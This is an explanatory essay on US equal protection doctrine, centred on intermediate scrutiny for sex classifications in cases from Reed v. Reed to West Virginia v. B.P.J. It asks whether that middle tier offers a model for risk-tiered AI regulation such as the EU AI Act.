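# The US intermediate standard for sex classifications as a model for tiered regulation of AI

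## What are the tiers of scrutiny, and why compare them with AI risk tiers?

The tiers of scrutiny are three tests that US courts use to decide whether a law may treat some people differently from others. Each test, or standard of review, sets how strong the government's reasons for a law must be. Courts apply the lowest standard, rational-basis review, to most laws and nearly always uphold them. They apply the highest, strict scrutiny, to laws that classify people by race and usually strike them down. The Supreme Court developed a standard between these two, intermediate scrutiny, in the 1970s for laws that treat men and women differently.

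AI regulators also sort what they regulate into levels, with few duties at the bottom, bans at the top and a middle level in between. American courts have used a middle level of scrutiny for fifty years. Their experience may help show whether such a level gives regulators usable scrutiny or only weaker protection.

### The Equal Protection Clause

All three tests come from the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868. The clause forbids any state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". Courts hold the federal government to the same obligation through the Fifth Amendment.

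Taken literally, the Equal Protection Clause would make legislation nearly impossible. An income tax with rising rates treats high earners worse than low earners, and a minimum age for buying alcohol treats a 20-year-old worse than a 21-year-old. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, a case about a Tennessee law restricting medical treatment for transgender minors, the Supreme Court (2025) repeated that "most legislation classifies for one purpose or another" and that some group ends up at a disadvantage.

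Courts therefore ask whether the government has a sufficient reason for the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of Congress, the answer depends on whom the law treats differently, what purpose the government gives, and the fit between the two, meaning how closely the law's dividing line matches that purpose. A law that bars everyone under twenty-one from buying alcohol to prevent drunk driving has an imperfect fit, because it restricts many twenty-year-olds who would drive sober and doesn't restrict the many forty-year-olds who drive drunk.

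How closely courts should review laws is partly a question about who governs. The Law & Liberty essay *Building the Tiers of Judicial Review* recounts that there were no tiers of scrutiny before 1937. The Supreme Court tested every law for reasonableness, and it struck down central parts of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the name of a "liberty of contract" that the Constitution does not mention. Roosevelt proposed adding justices to the Court, and Congress considered a constitutional amendment that would have let it override the Court's rulings. In 1937 a majority of the justices gave way and began to defer to legislatures on economic matters.

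Courts then had to explain when they would still intervene. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), Justice Harlan Stone suggested in a footnote that closer review might remain proper for three kinds of law: those that conflict with a specific prohibition in the Constitution, those that restrict the political processes people use to get bad laws repealed, and those directed at "discrete and insular minorities" whom prejudice may shut out of those processes. For other laws, voters can correct the legislature themselves. The Supreme Court still defers to legislatures on the ground that the Constitution presumes "even improvident decisions will eventually be rectified by the democratic processes".

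The *Law & Liberty* essay concludes that the tiers exist to restrain judges, and that removing them would increase judicial power rather than individual freedom. The text of the clause doesn't mention tiers, however, and some scholars think they disguise judges' own preferences. Justice Thurgood Marshall wanted to replace them with a sliding scale that a court could adjust to each case. Tiers, whether in court or in regulation, allow less of that adjustment but provide a rule that people can state in advance.

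### The three standards

The table follows the formulas in *Skrmetti* and in the Congressional Research Service's one-page chart, *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026). The trigger is the feature of a law that determines which standard courts apply.

| Standard | Trigger | Required purpose | Required fit | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Any other classification, such as age, income or disability | Legitimate | Rationally related | The challenger |
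| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex; birth to unmarried parents | Important | Substantially related | The government |
| Strict scrutiny | Race, national origin, sometimes alienage (not being a citizen); also laws that burden a fundamental right | Compelling | Narrowly tailored | The government |

The tiers of scrutiny apply only when a law burdens or benefits someone. The government may, for example, record people's race and sex in a census without facing equal protection review.

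The last column matters as much as the adjectives. Under rational-basis review, the challenger has to rule out every conceivable justification for the law, including those no legislator had in mind. The government doesn't have to prove that the law works. In 1981 the Court upheld Minnesota's ban on plastic nonreturnable milk jugs because the legislature could rationally have thought the ban would help the environment, whether or not it actually would. Robert Farrell's *Successful Rational Basis Claims in the Supreme Court* counts ten wins for challengers and one hundred losses under this standard in the twenty-five years up to 1996.

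Strict scrutiny used to be about as predictable in the other direction. Farrell quotes the constitutional scholar Gerald Gunther, who described the 1960s Court's review as "'strict' in theory and fatal in fact" under the higher standard and "minimal scrutiny in theory and virtually none in fact" under the lower one. On that account, the choice of standard all but decided the case before a judge looked at the particular law. This made it hard to choose a standard for sex classifications, because almost all of them would have been upheld under the lowest and struck down under the highest.

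### How the middle standard arose

The Supreme Court approached sex classifications indirectly, starting with *Reed v. Reed* (1971). Richard Reed, a minor, had died in Idaho in 1967, leaving belongings and savings worth less than $1,000 in all. His separated parents, Sally and Cecil Reed, each applied to administer the estate. Idaho law ranked fathers and mothers equally but provided that among equally entitled applicants "males must be preferred to females". The probate judge appointed Cecil, apparently without considering which parent would do the job better.

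Idaho's highest court defended the rule as a way to spare judges a hearing on the merits of each applicant. The US Supreme Court used the language of the lowest standard when it asked whether the applicants' sex bore a "rational relationship" to a state objective. It granted that reducing the workload of probate courts was "not without some legitimacy", but it struck the preference down as arbitrary.

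That result is hard to reconcile with the test the Court said it was using. Always choosing the man does avoid hearings, and that would normally be enough under ordinary rational-basis review. Within a year, in a passage Farrell quotes, Gunther wrote that the outcome made little sense without "some special sensitivity to sex as a classifying factor". *Reed* therefore used the wording of the lowest standard, but its reasoning fits a stricter one that did not yet have a name.

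Lower courts disagreed about how to interpret it, and within two years the Supreme Court had to address the question directly in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, had applied for a larger housing allowance and for medical benefits for her husband. A serviceman received these for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband depended on her for more than half of his support. The government conceded that the difference served only administrative convenience.

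Eight of the nine justices found the rule unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Supreme Court Decisions & Women’s Rights*, Justice William Brennan, who was assigned the majority opinion, first circulated a cautious draft that left the standard of review unchanged. He attached a note asking whether his colleagues would treat sex as the Court already treated race. Justices Douglas, White and Marshall said yes. With Brennan, that made four votes for strict scrutiny, one short of the five needed for a binding ruling.

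Brennan did not get a fifth vote for strict scrutiny. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the outcome in a single sentence that cited *Reed*. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justice Blackmun, thought *Reed* was enough to decide the case. Powell also thought the Court should not settle the question while the states were voting on the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the Constitution. Congress had sent the amendment to the states for ratification, and thirty of the required thirty-eight had approved it. Only Justice William Rehnquist would have upheld the rule. Brennan published his argument for strict scrutiny anyway, but as a plurality opinion, so it did not bind other courts.

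Three years later, Brennan won a majority by proposing a less demanding standard. *Craig v. Boren* (1976) concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at eighteen but men only at twenty-one. Writing for the Supreme Court, Brennan held that a law may classify by sex only if its purpose is "important" and the classification is "substantially related" to achieving it. Four justices joined him. He presented this test as one that previous cases had established, and gave *Reed* as his main example.

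Few justices accepted that account. "Important" was plainly a halfway point between "legitimate" and "compelling". The Supreme Court Historical Society points out that "substantially related" echoed a 1920 decision, which required a "fair and substantial relation" between a classification and its purpose, and that most courts citing that decision were upholding a law. The wording therefore did not show how demanding the new test would be, which would depend on how judges applied it.

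The other opinions in *Craig* show little enthusiasm for a third tier. Powell acknowledged that people would call the approach "middle-tier", but said he "would not welcome a further subdividing of equal protection analysis". Justice John Paul Stevens objected even to having two standards, writing that "There is only one Equal Protection Clause". Rehnquist, dissenting, said the majority had taken the test "out of thin air". He asked, "How is this Court to divine what objectives are important?" and said the test's terms were so vague that they invited judges to apply their own opinions.

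The main author of the middle standard wanted strict scrutiny but did not have the votes, so the standard was a compromise. This matters to anyone who proposes it as a model for regulation, because nobody on the Court had argued that three was the best number of levels or that this was the best place for the middle one. The standard has lasted, however. In June 2026, a Supreme Court majority applied nearly the same words in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* to state laws that reserve women's and girls' sports teams for biological females.

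### What an AI risk tier is

An AI risk tier is a category that a law or regulator uses to set the duties of an AI system's makers and users according to the system's level of risk. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few practices, allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet a set of duties, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. A spam filter falls in the bottom tier. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must carry out a conformity assessment before sale, a check, often by the provider itself, that the product meets the legal requirements. A middle tier, in court doctrine or in regulation, is any level between the lightest and the heaviest.

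### What the comparison can and cannot assume

Courts use tiers of scrutiny to judge a government's reasons for a law already passed, and only when someone sues. Regulators use risk tiers to set duties in advance, often for systems nobody has built yet. A court can weigh evidence from both sides of a real dispute, but its help can come late. Sally Reed waited about four years for her ruling. By the time the justices heard *Craig*, both of the young men who had sued were twenty-one and could legally buy beer, so the case survived only because a beer seller had sued with them.

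Stricter tiers also constrain different parties in the two systems. A higher standard of review, such as intermediate scrutiny, protects people from the state by making it harder for the government to act. In AI regulation, the government protects people from products by demanding more of private companies at higher risk tiers.

The two systems also differ in what triggers a tier. The level of court scrutiny depends on the kind of line a law draws and only a little on how much is at stake. The middle standard arose from cases about an estate of under $1,000 and the right to buy weak beer. *Skrmetti* concerned medical treatment with serious consequences for the minors involved, yet the majority applied the lowest standard because, in its view, the law classified by age and medical use and not by sex. The dissenters disagreed. AI tiers are supposed to depend on the stakes, though whether they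 do is a separate question. This difference alone may prevent a lesson from the courts from applying to AI.

The comparison needs a fixed meaning for the claim that a middle tier "works". Three conditions make it up.

The middle tier has to produce different results from the tiers above and below it. Intermediate scrutiny would be the same in practice as strict scrutiny if laws always failed it, and the same as rational-basis review if they always passed. *Frontiero* doesn't show that the standard affects results, because eight justices reached the same result while disagreeing about the standard. *Craig* is better evidence, because the trial court upheld the beer law on the state's traffic statistics under what it thought was a rational-basis test, and the Supreme Court struck the law down on the same statistics under the new intermediate standard. In *B. P. J.*, by contrast, the majority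 upheld the sports laws under intermediate scrutiny. Similarly, a middle tier for AI would have to make companies do things they would not have done in the tier below, without imposing everything the tier above would.

People also have to be able to predict how a middle tier will be applied. Rehnquist objected that the word "important" made this difficult, and his objection matters more for a regulator than for a court. A legislature that guesses wrong loses a law but can pass another. A company needs to know its duties before it spends money on a product, and the people the product affects need to know what they can insist on.

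Finally, the tier has to protect people better than the one below it, with less burden than the one above. In court, the protection goes to people whom a law sorts by sex, and the burden is that the government may no longer make some useful laws. In AI regulation, the burden includes testing, paperwork, delay and products that are never released. A tier that produced distinct and predictable results would meet the other two conditions, but it would fail this one if it left nobody safer.

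## How does intermediate scrutiny decide a case?

A court applying intermediate scrutiny first asks whether the law classifies people by sex, which is all the challenger has to show. The government then has to identify the law's purpose and show that the purpose is important and that the classification is substantially related to it. The government loses if it fails on any of these points.

The Supreme Court has made these questions more demanding since *Craig v. Boren*, mostly in two cases that state colleges lost. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), a male nurse challenged a nursing school that admitted only women. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the federal government challenged a military college that admitted only men.

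### Does the law classify by sex?

Joe Hogan, a nursing supervisor at a medical center in Columbus, Mississippi, wanted a bachelor's degree in nursing, which would have raised his pay. The state university in Columbus offered one but rejected him solely because he was a man, although it would let him sit in on classes without credit. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that a rule that expressly sorts applicants by sex gets intermediate scrutiny, whether it excludes men or women. The Court has since repeated that "all gender-based classifications" face heightened scrutiny (Clarke, 2025).

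Justice Powell thought the majority's approach too mechanical. Two other public universities in Mississippi offered men the same degree, 147 and 178 miles away, so in his view Hogan had suffered only an inconvenience. More than 40,000 women had chosen the Columbus university over the years, although they could have gone to a mixed one. Powell would have applied a less demanding test to a rule that gave women an extra choice. O'Connor answered that the test stays the same even if a judge finds a law's objective acceptable. She added that every sex classification gives one sex a benefit or choice that the other lacks, so the benefit does not justify the classification.

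### What is the law's purpose?

Intermediate scrutiny now requires the government's real reason for a law, not just a conceivable one, but *Craig* did not require this. In 1972 Oklahoma made eighteen the age of adulthood for both sexes, except for men buying 3.2% beer. The Supreme Court Historical Society recounts that the state defended the exception as a traffic safety measure instead of explaining why the legislature had kept it. Oklahoma preserved no record of its legislators' reasons, and its lawyer conceded to the justices that he could not say traffic safety was the actual one. Brennan also had doubts, but he accepted the purpose for the sake of argument and left open whether a court must reject a "convenient, but false, post hoc rationalization".

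In *Hogan*, O'Connor tested the state's stated purpose. Mississippi said that admitting only women made up for past discrimination against them. States may pursue that aim, and the Court had upheld a federal law that gave female naval officers thirteen years of service before mandatory discharge, against nine for men, because women could not serve in combat and so had fewer chances of promotion. O'Connor looked for a similar disadvantage in nursing and found none. In 1970, the year before the school's first class enrolled, women earned 94% of the nursing bachelor's degrees in Mississippi and 98.6% nationwide. She concluded that the state had not shown that compensation was the policy's actual purpose.

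Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion in *Virginia* required a justification to be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation". Virginia argued that its all-male college, the Virginia Military Institute, added variety to public higher education. Ginsburg checked this claim against the state's history. When Virginia founded the institute in 1839, it provided no higher education for women. By the mid-1970s every other public college in the state admitted both men and women, and in 1990 a state commission said that colleges should treat students "without regard to sex, race, or ethnic origin". A state trying to offer its students a range of options would also not have reserved this one for men.

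A law's actual purpose can be hard to identify because legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons. Courts have to infer a purpose from whatever records and history exist, so a government is in a better position if it explains its reasons when it passes a law. O'Connor contrasted Mississippi with Congress, which had discussed women's lower earnings before it gave them a more generous formula for Social Security pensions. The Court upheld that formula in 1977.

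### Is the purpose important?

None of these opinions defines "important", so Rehnquist's complaint about the word still applies, but the cases do give examples. In *Craig*, Brennan counted public health and safety as important but not the convenience of probate judges. The majority in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* counted safety and fair competition in girls' sports as important, according to the Congressional Research Service.

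O'Connor added that some purposes are not even legitimate. A law fails if its purpose is to exclude or "protect" one sex because lawmakers presume its members to be weaker or less able, and the court need not ask how well the law works. She mentioned a Michigan law, which the Court had upheld in 1948, that barred most women from tending bar, supposedly to prevent moral and social problems.

Governments can usually name an acceptable purpose, so how a court describes the purpose often matters more than how important it is. Virginia and the trial judge described the goal as single-sex education. That description makes excluding women necessary by definition, and a state could justify almost any separation of the sexes the same way, by writing the exclusion into the goal. Ginsburg called the argument "notably circular" and instead took the purpose from the Virginia Military Institute's mission,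 which was to produce "citizen-soldiers" ready for civilian leadership and national defense. Women could be citizens and soldiers too, so excluding all of them did little for that goal.

### Is the classification substantially related to the purpose?

Oklahoma lost *Craig* on this last question. The state offered many statistics, and the Supreme Court considered the arrest rates for driving under the influence of alcohol the most relevant. Police had arrested 2% of men aged eighteen to twenty and 0.18% of women of the same age.

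The arrest rates were 2% for young men and 0.18% for young women, so a young man was about eleven times as likely to be arrested. That comparison favored the state. Brennan looked instead at the share of young men whom police had arrested. Police arrested about 20 out of 1,000, but the ban covered all 1,000, so it restricted about 980 men whom police had not arrested. Police arrested about two out of 1,000 young women, all of whom were free to buy the beer. Brennan granted that the difference was "not trivial in a statistical sense". But if the state wanted to use maleness as a proxy for drunk driving, meaning a stand-in for a trait that is harder to observe, he considered 2% "an unduly tenuous 'fit'".

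Both calculations are correct. The ratio compares the arrest rates of the two groups, and the 2% is the share of restricted men whom the police arrested. Even if police had arrested only one young woman in 5,000, which would have made the ratio a hundred to one, the ban would still have restricted the 980 men with no arrest.

The fit may have been even weaker than Brennan thought. A footnote in his opinion lists 427 young men and 24 young women arrested for drunk driving, a ratio of about eighteen to one. Adding the arrests for drunkenness, 966 men and 102 women, lowers the ratio to about eleven to one. The figures of 2% and 0.18% have the same ratio, so they probably cover both offenses if Oklahoma had about as many young women as young men. In that case, police arrested about 0.6% of young men for drunk driving.

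Brennan also found problems with the data:

- Arrests depend on what police choose to do. Brennan suspected that officers arrested reckless young men but escorted young women home. Arrest figures also miss drunk drivers who are never caught, and he knew of no way to estimate their number from Oklahoma's evidence.
- The state gathered its figures while the law was in force and had nothing to compare them with, so they could not show whether the law worked.
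- No study measured the effect of 3.2% beer, which Oklahoma itself classed as "nonintoxicating".
- A roadside survey in Oklahoma City in 1972 found more than a trace of alcohol in the blood of 14.6% of male drivers under twenty and 11.5% of female drivers under twenty. That gap is far smaller than the gap in arrests.
- Men's arrests stayed disproportionately high at older ages, which gave the state no reason to draw its line at twenty-one.

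The law banned selling the beer to young men but didn't even stop them from drinking it, since an eighteen-year-old woman could buy it and pass it to the man she was with.

The 2% figure does not decide the case on its own, however. The poor fit mattered in *Craig* because the law classified people by sex. Police arrest few drivers of any kind, so almost any rule aimed at a rare harm will mostly restrict people who would never have caused it. An ordinary drinking age of twenty-one restricts even more of these people than Oklahoma's law did, yet it would almost certainly survive rational-basis review.

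Brennan argued that if statistics alone could justify such classifications, a state could decide who may drink by religion or race. Studies had found the lowest rates of problem drinking among Jews and Italian Catholics, and a 1975 survey had found fewer moderate-to-heavy drinkers among black teenagers than among any other group it covered. He wrote that proving broad social claims with statistics "is a dubious business" and in tension with the philosophy behind the Equal Protection Clause.

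Brennan did not say what percentage would have been enough, and no later case has supplied one, so a legislature with good data cannot predict whether its law will survive. He did say that a legislature would be safer taking sex out of the rule or setting up a procedure to check whether the generalization holds in a particular case.

In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that allowed judges to order husbands, but not wives, to pay alimony after a divorce. The Court's reasoning, which is reprinted in *Equal Protection*, a chapter of an Oregon State University open textbook, was that Alabama's judges already held a hearing on each couple's finances, so they could see which spouse needed support and had no reason to guess based on sex.

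A court can also find poor fit without statistics. Mississippi's nursing school claimed that women did better without men in the classroom, but it let men audit its courses and participate fully. O'Connor wrote that this practice "fatally undermines" the claim. According to the evidence in the case, the men's presence affected neither the teaching nor the women's performance.

### An "exceedingly persuasive justification"

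In *Hogan*, O'Connor summed up the government's burden as showing an "exceedingly persuasive justification", a phrase she took from earlier cases. She wrote that a government meets this burden by showing "at least" that the classification serves an important objective and is substantially related to achieving it. She did not present the phrase as a separate test, but "at least" makes the two-part test a minimum, so a court could require more.

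Ginsburg began her analysis in *Virginia* with the phrase and returned to it repeatedly. She also wrote that the justification must not rely on "overbroad generalizations" about the talents, capacities or preferences of men and women. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent excerpted by Education Week (1996), accused the majority of redefining intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service still included the phrase in its statement of the test in July 2026.

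### A generalization about most women

The Virginia Military Institute trained its cadets, about 1,300 of them, by what it called the adversative method, which relied on physical hardship, mental stress and a complete lack of privacy. New cadets went through seven months of the "rat line", a regime about as intense as Marine Corps boot camp. In the two years before the federal government sued in 1990, 347 women asked the institute about admission, and it answered none of them.

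Virginia's expert witnesses testified that men tend to need an adversative atmosphere while women tend to thrive in a cooperative one. The federal government did not dispute these averages, and Ginsburg assumed for the decision that most women would not choose the institute's method. But the trial judge had found that some women could do everything the institute asked of its cadets, and both sides agreed that some could meet the physical standards it set for men. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Virginia, holding that estimates about most women cannot justify excluding those "whose talent and capacity place them outside the average description".

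Ginsburg also pointed out that Virginia had never claimed its method suited most men. Many men would have hated it. Yet the state let each man decide whether to apply, while it judged every woman by an average.

Virginia's better argument was that admitting even a few capable women would force changes so drastic that they would destroy the method for everybody. If that were true, it would not matter how able any particular woman was. Ginsburg accepted that the institute would have to change its housing and parts of its physical training, but she considered the larger prediction unproved. She compared it with old warnings about women in law schools and at the federal military academies, where women had since graduated at the top of their classes. Nobody could be certain what would happen at the institute, because it had never admitted a woman. The outcome therefore depended largely on the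 burden of proof, which intermediate scrutiny places on the state. Under rational-basis review, the same uncertainty would have favored Virginia.

The state had meanwhile offered women a separate leadership program at Mary Baldwin College, a private women's college. The program used a cooperative method, without barracks life, and its students could not study engineering there. The Court rejected the program as a remedy because, although it might have suited the average woman the experts described, the women with a claim were those who wanted military training and could complete it.

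### Why an accurate proxy can fail

Oklahoma could point to arrests of only one young man in fifty, whereas Ginsburg was willing to assume that Virginia was right about what most women would choose. The Court rejected both states' rules. The legal scholar Mary Anne Case wrote in 2000 that virtually every sex-based rule the Court had struck down in the previous twenty-five years used a proxy that was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate". A group of law professors quote her finding in the brief they filed in *B. P. J.* as Equal Protection Scholars.

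*Craig* fits that description in one direction only. Men made up about eleven in twelve of the arrests, so someone who knew only that police had arrested a person could safely guess that the person was a man. But someone who knew only that a person was a man, and guessed that he had been arrested, would almost always have been wrong.

*Frontiero* is a clearer example. In 1973 wives were much more likely than husbands to depend on a spouse's pay, and the justices who struck down the Air Force rule recognized this. As the Equal Protection Scholars point out, the rule failed even though it let couples prove that the husband was dependent. In 1980 the Court also struck down a workers' compensation law that paid widows automatically but required widowers to prove that they qualified. In both cases the government had a reasonably accurate presumption and a way to correct its errors, but only one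 sex had to supply the proof.

Case's finding covers only rules that courts struck down. It shows that a rule can be accurate and still fail, but not how often accurate rules survive. It also predates *B. P. J.* by a quarter of a century.

An accurate proxy can still be suspect because the rule that relies on it may help make it accurate. Women earned nearly all nursing degrees in 1970, and a state that reserves nursing school places for women helps keep it that way. O'Connor called the assumption that nursing is women's work "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Brennan similarly suspected that Oklahoma police who expected young men to be reckless would produce arrest figures that appeared to confirm that expectation.

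*The Anti-Stereotyping Principle in Constitutional Sex Discrimination Law* (Franklin 2010) traces the leading cases of the 1970s to a theory about stereotypes. Men brought most of those cases, and scholars have long criticized Ginsburg, who argued several of them, because they think her strategy gave the Court a narrow, formal idea of equality. Franklin disagrees. A male plaintiff makes sense if the harm is the government holding people to sex roles. A rule that assumes husbands support their wives costs a couple money when the wife supports the husband, whichever of them sues.

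### The exception for "real differences"

Intermediate scrutiny allows some sex classifications. Ginsburg wrote in *Virginia* that physical differences between men and women are "enduring", although courts no longer accept supposed inherent differences as a ground for classifying people by race. She also said that governments may classify by sex to compensate women for economic disadvantages or to promote equal opportunity at work, but not to keep women in an inferior position.

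Courts have tended to find a close enough fit when a law rests on bodily differences. Cahill's *Sex Equality’s Irreconcilable Differences* gives pregnancy, anatomy and strength as examples. In the latest case, *B. P. J.*, which concerned sports laws, the majority relied on "inherent physical differences between the sexes" to explain why federal education rules permit separate teams. It then held that limiting girls' teams to biological females was substantially related to safety and fairness.

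Strength differs from pregnancy, however, because men and women overlap in strength, while only one sex can become pregnant. A rule about pregnancy therefore need not rely on an average, but a rule that treats all men as stronger generalizes much as Virginia did when it excluded women from its military institute. Some women could meet the institute's physical standards, and the Court's remedy for women who needed something different was to adjust the training, whereas in *B. P. J.* it upheld an exclusion.

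The two results may be consistent. A sporting contest ranks people by physical performance, so an athlete with an advantage takes a place from someone else, while a woman who completes the institute's training doesn't make any man's training worse. But that explanation depends on the purpose of sport as well as on biology. It also leaves open whether a rule must fit each person. The Court has treated unmarried fathers differently on that question in different citizenship cases.

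Scholars disagree about whether the exception should exist. Cahill objects that the law treats biology as if it could not be a stereotype or express prejudice, although governments once defended racial discrimination on biological grounds too. Baker, in *Gender (Discrimination) Trouble*, responds to scholars who want the law to question nearly every distinction between men and women. Baker argues that the law will always have to decide when people with female anatomy should be treated differently, even if the meaning of "male" and "female" is now more contested.

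Pregnancy shows why the boundary is hard to draw, because a bodily difference can explain why a law mentions only women without justifying how it treats them. *Struck by Stereotype* (Siegel and Siegel, 2010) examines a brief that Ginsburg wrote in 1972 for an Air Force officer whose pregnancy meant automatic discharge. The difference between the sexes was real, since no man could be discharged for pregnancy. But pregnancy alone did not show that the officer could no longer do her job, and Ginsburg regarded such rules as a core case of sex discrimination because they enforced traditional roles.

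Congress later adopted Ginsburg's view for employment, with a statute that defines pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination. The Supreme Court has not adopted it for the Constitution. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the majority said a law regulating abortion does not classify by sex. On that view, the government does not have to answer the other three questions.

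## What decides which standard applies?

A court chooses the standard of review before it weighs the government's reasons. The choice depends on how a law classifies people, so a trivial rule that sorts them by sex gets intermediate scrutiny, while a rule with grave consequences that sorts them by income gets rational-basis review.

### The kind of line, not the size of the harm

The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, decided in 1973, the same year as *Frontiero*. Families from poor districts challenged the way Texas paid for its public schools. Apart from federal aid, about half the money came from the state and half from local property taxes. The state's half paid for a basic program with one teacher for every 25 students, and each district could add whatever its own taxes brought in. Edgewood, a poor district, added $26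 per pupil in 1967. Districts with more valuable property could add far more, and they spent much of it on extra teachers and higher salaries.

The justices upheld this system by five votes to four. According to Education Week's *After 50 Years, a U.S. Supreme Court Decision on Educational Equity* (2023), they held that wealth does not define a "suspect class", the Court's term for a group whose treatment calls for the strictest review. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, called education "one of the most important services performed by the State" in a passage that Constitutional Law Reporter (2017) reprints. But the Constitution does not guarantee education, so Texas needed only a rational reason, and local control of schools was enough. Three years later, in *Craig*, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule about weak beer because it treated young men and women differently.

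The stakes do matter when a law burdens a fundamental right, because courts then apply strict scrutiny. But under *Rodriguez*, a right is fundamental only if the Constitution protects it, no matter how much people depend on it.

Powell's reasons for restraint were mostly practical. Judges know little about school finance, and every tax falls more heavily on some people than on others. Local property taxes also pay for police, fire protection and hospitals, so the U.S. Supreme Court would have struggled to confine a ruling against Texas to schools. If serious harm were enough to trigger close review, judges would supervise much of what governments spend.

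There is also a principled reason for sex classifications to trigger closer review. Such laws have so often rested on stereotypes that judges have reason to question the legislature's motives, whereas a legislature that sorts people by income usually has an ordinary financial reason. The trigger therefore directs judges to the laws most likely to have bad reasons behind them, rather than those that would do the most damage if the legislature had made an honest mistake.

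### How a group qualifies for protection

In *Frontiero*, Justice Brennan explained why the Supreme Court should be as suspicious of sex classifications as of racial ones. He gave four main reasons:

- Women had suffered a long history of discrimination, much of it in law. For much of the nineteenth century they could not hold office, serve on juries or sue in their own names, and most could not vote until 1920.
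- Sex is highly visible, and people cannot choose it. Brennan thought it unfair to impose a legal burden for an accident of birth.
- Sex often has no bearing on a person's ability. Brennan used this point to distinguish it from intelligence and physical disability, which are also largely beyond a person's control.
- Women had little political power. Brennan conceded in a footnote that they are not a small minority, but no woman had ever been president or a Supreme Court justice. In 1973 there were no women in the Senate and 14 in the House of Representatives.

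The U.S. Supreme Court later justified intermediate scrutiny on much the same grounds. Justice Samuel Alito reviewed the later decisions in a separate opinion in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). He concluded that a group needs a strong showing on several of these grounds.

These reasons explain fairly well why the Court refused to apply a stricter standard to some groups. Older people cannot change their age, but the Court found in 1976 that they had not experienced a comparable history of unequal treatment. It considered poor people too "large, diverse, and amorphous" a group, although they have often been treated with contempt.

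The reasons on Brennan's list explain less well which groups the Court did accept. Laws that disadvantage people born to unmarried parents get intermediate scrutiny, although that trait is not visible. State laws that disadvantage noncitizens often get strict scrutiny, although a noncitizen may become a citizen. Alito and Justice Amy Coney Barrett attribute the treatment of noncitizens largely to federal control over immigration, which is unrelated to Brennan's list. Barrett found no case in which the Court had used the modern version of the test to add a group.

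Judges have also treated protective laws as evidence both for and against closer review. Brennan supported closer review by citing federal laws against sex discrimination as a sign that Congress, too, considered sex classifications harmful. Twelve years later, the Court counted laws that helped people with intellectual disabilities against closer review, because it took them as a sign that legislators were not hostile to this group. A group's case for closer review can therefore suffer if it has no protective laws, and also if it has so many that it seems not to need the courts.

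A group also keeps its protection when its position improves. Four of the nine justices who decided *Skrmetti* were women, and all nine accepted that sex classifications still get intermediate scrutiny.

The larger mismatch is that Brennan's reasons are about women, but any classification by sex triggers the standard. The men who sued in *Craig* and *Hogan* belonged to a group that had always held most political power. Clarke, in *Scrutinizing Sex*, defends the broader trigger. On this view, a court should first ask only whether the law classifies by sex, and should consider its purpose and effects later, when the government has to justify it. That simplifies the first step, because a judge need not decide who is worse off before choosing a standard. But a law meant to help women then faces the same test as one meant to exclude them.

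### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A trigger based on how a law classifies people can miss laws that reach nearly the same result through a different classification. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for state civil service jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court acknowledged that the effect on women's job opportunities was "severe". It still applied the lowest standard, because the law distinguished "between veterans and nonveterans, not between men and women".

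A challenger can get closer review of a neutral rule by proving that the legislature intended to discriminate. The legislature must have chosen the rule at least partly because it would hurt women, and knowing that it would is not enough. Massachusetts had not chosen its veterans' preference even partly for that reason. If the state had written "men" instead of "veterans", it would have had to defend the preference under intermediate scrutiny.

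The ruling has a reasonable basis. Many men in Massachusetts had never served, and they lost out to veterans just as women did. Almost every law also affects some groups more than others, so if effects alone triggered close review, a large share of legislation would face it. But the pool of veterans reflected the military's own sex imbalance. The trial court in *Frontiero* had noted that about 99% of the armed forces were male. The preference carried that imbalance into the civil service, and no government had to justify the result.

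The Court had already taken a similar approach to pregnancy in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974). California's disability insurance did not cover certain disabilities resulting from pregnancy. The Court reasoned that the program divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons", and that the second group included women. It therefore concluded that the exclusion did not classify by sex, even though it affected only women.

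### A group the Court refused but still protected

In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city had used its zoning ordinance to block a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The Court had to decide whether they were a "quasi-suspect" class, a group whose treatment triggers intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that their disabilities were permanent and that they had faced prejudice. But it refused to give them that status because they differed greatly from one another and states often have good reasons to treat them differently from other people, such as when providing care. It also pointed out that many other groups lack the votes to get the laws they want.

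The city should then have won easily under rational-basis review. Instead, the Court looked for evidence that this home would cause problems that similar buildings would not. It found none and struck down the permit requirement as a product of "irrational prejudice".

*Cleburne* therefore resembles *Reed*, in which the Court also named the lowest standard but applied something stricter. The Court second-guessed the city even though it had kept people with intellectual disabilities out of the middle tier partly to prevent judges from second-guessing legislators. The result may have been fair to the residents, but it made the lowest tier harder to predict, because the Court did not say when a city would need real evidence and when an imagined reason would be enough.

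### Does a ban on a treatment classify by sex?

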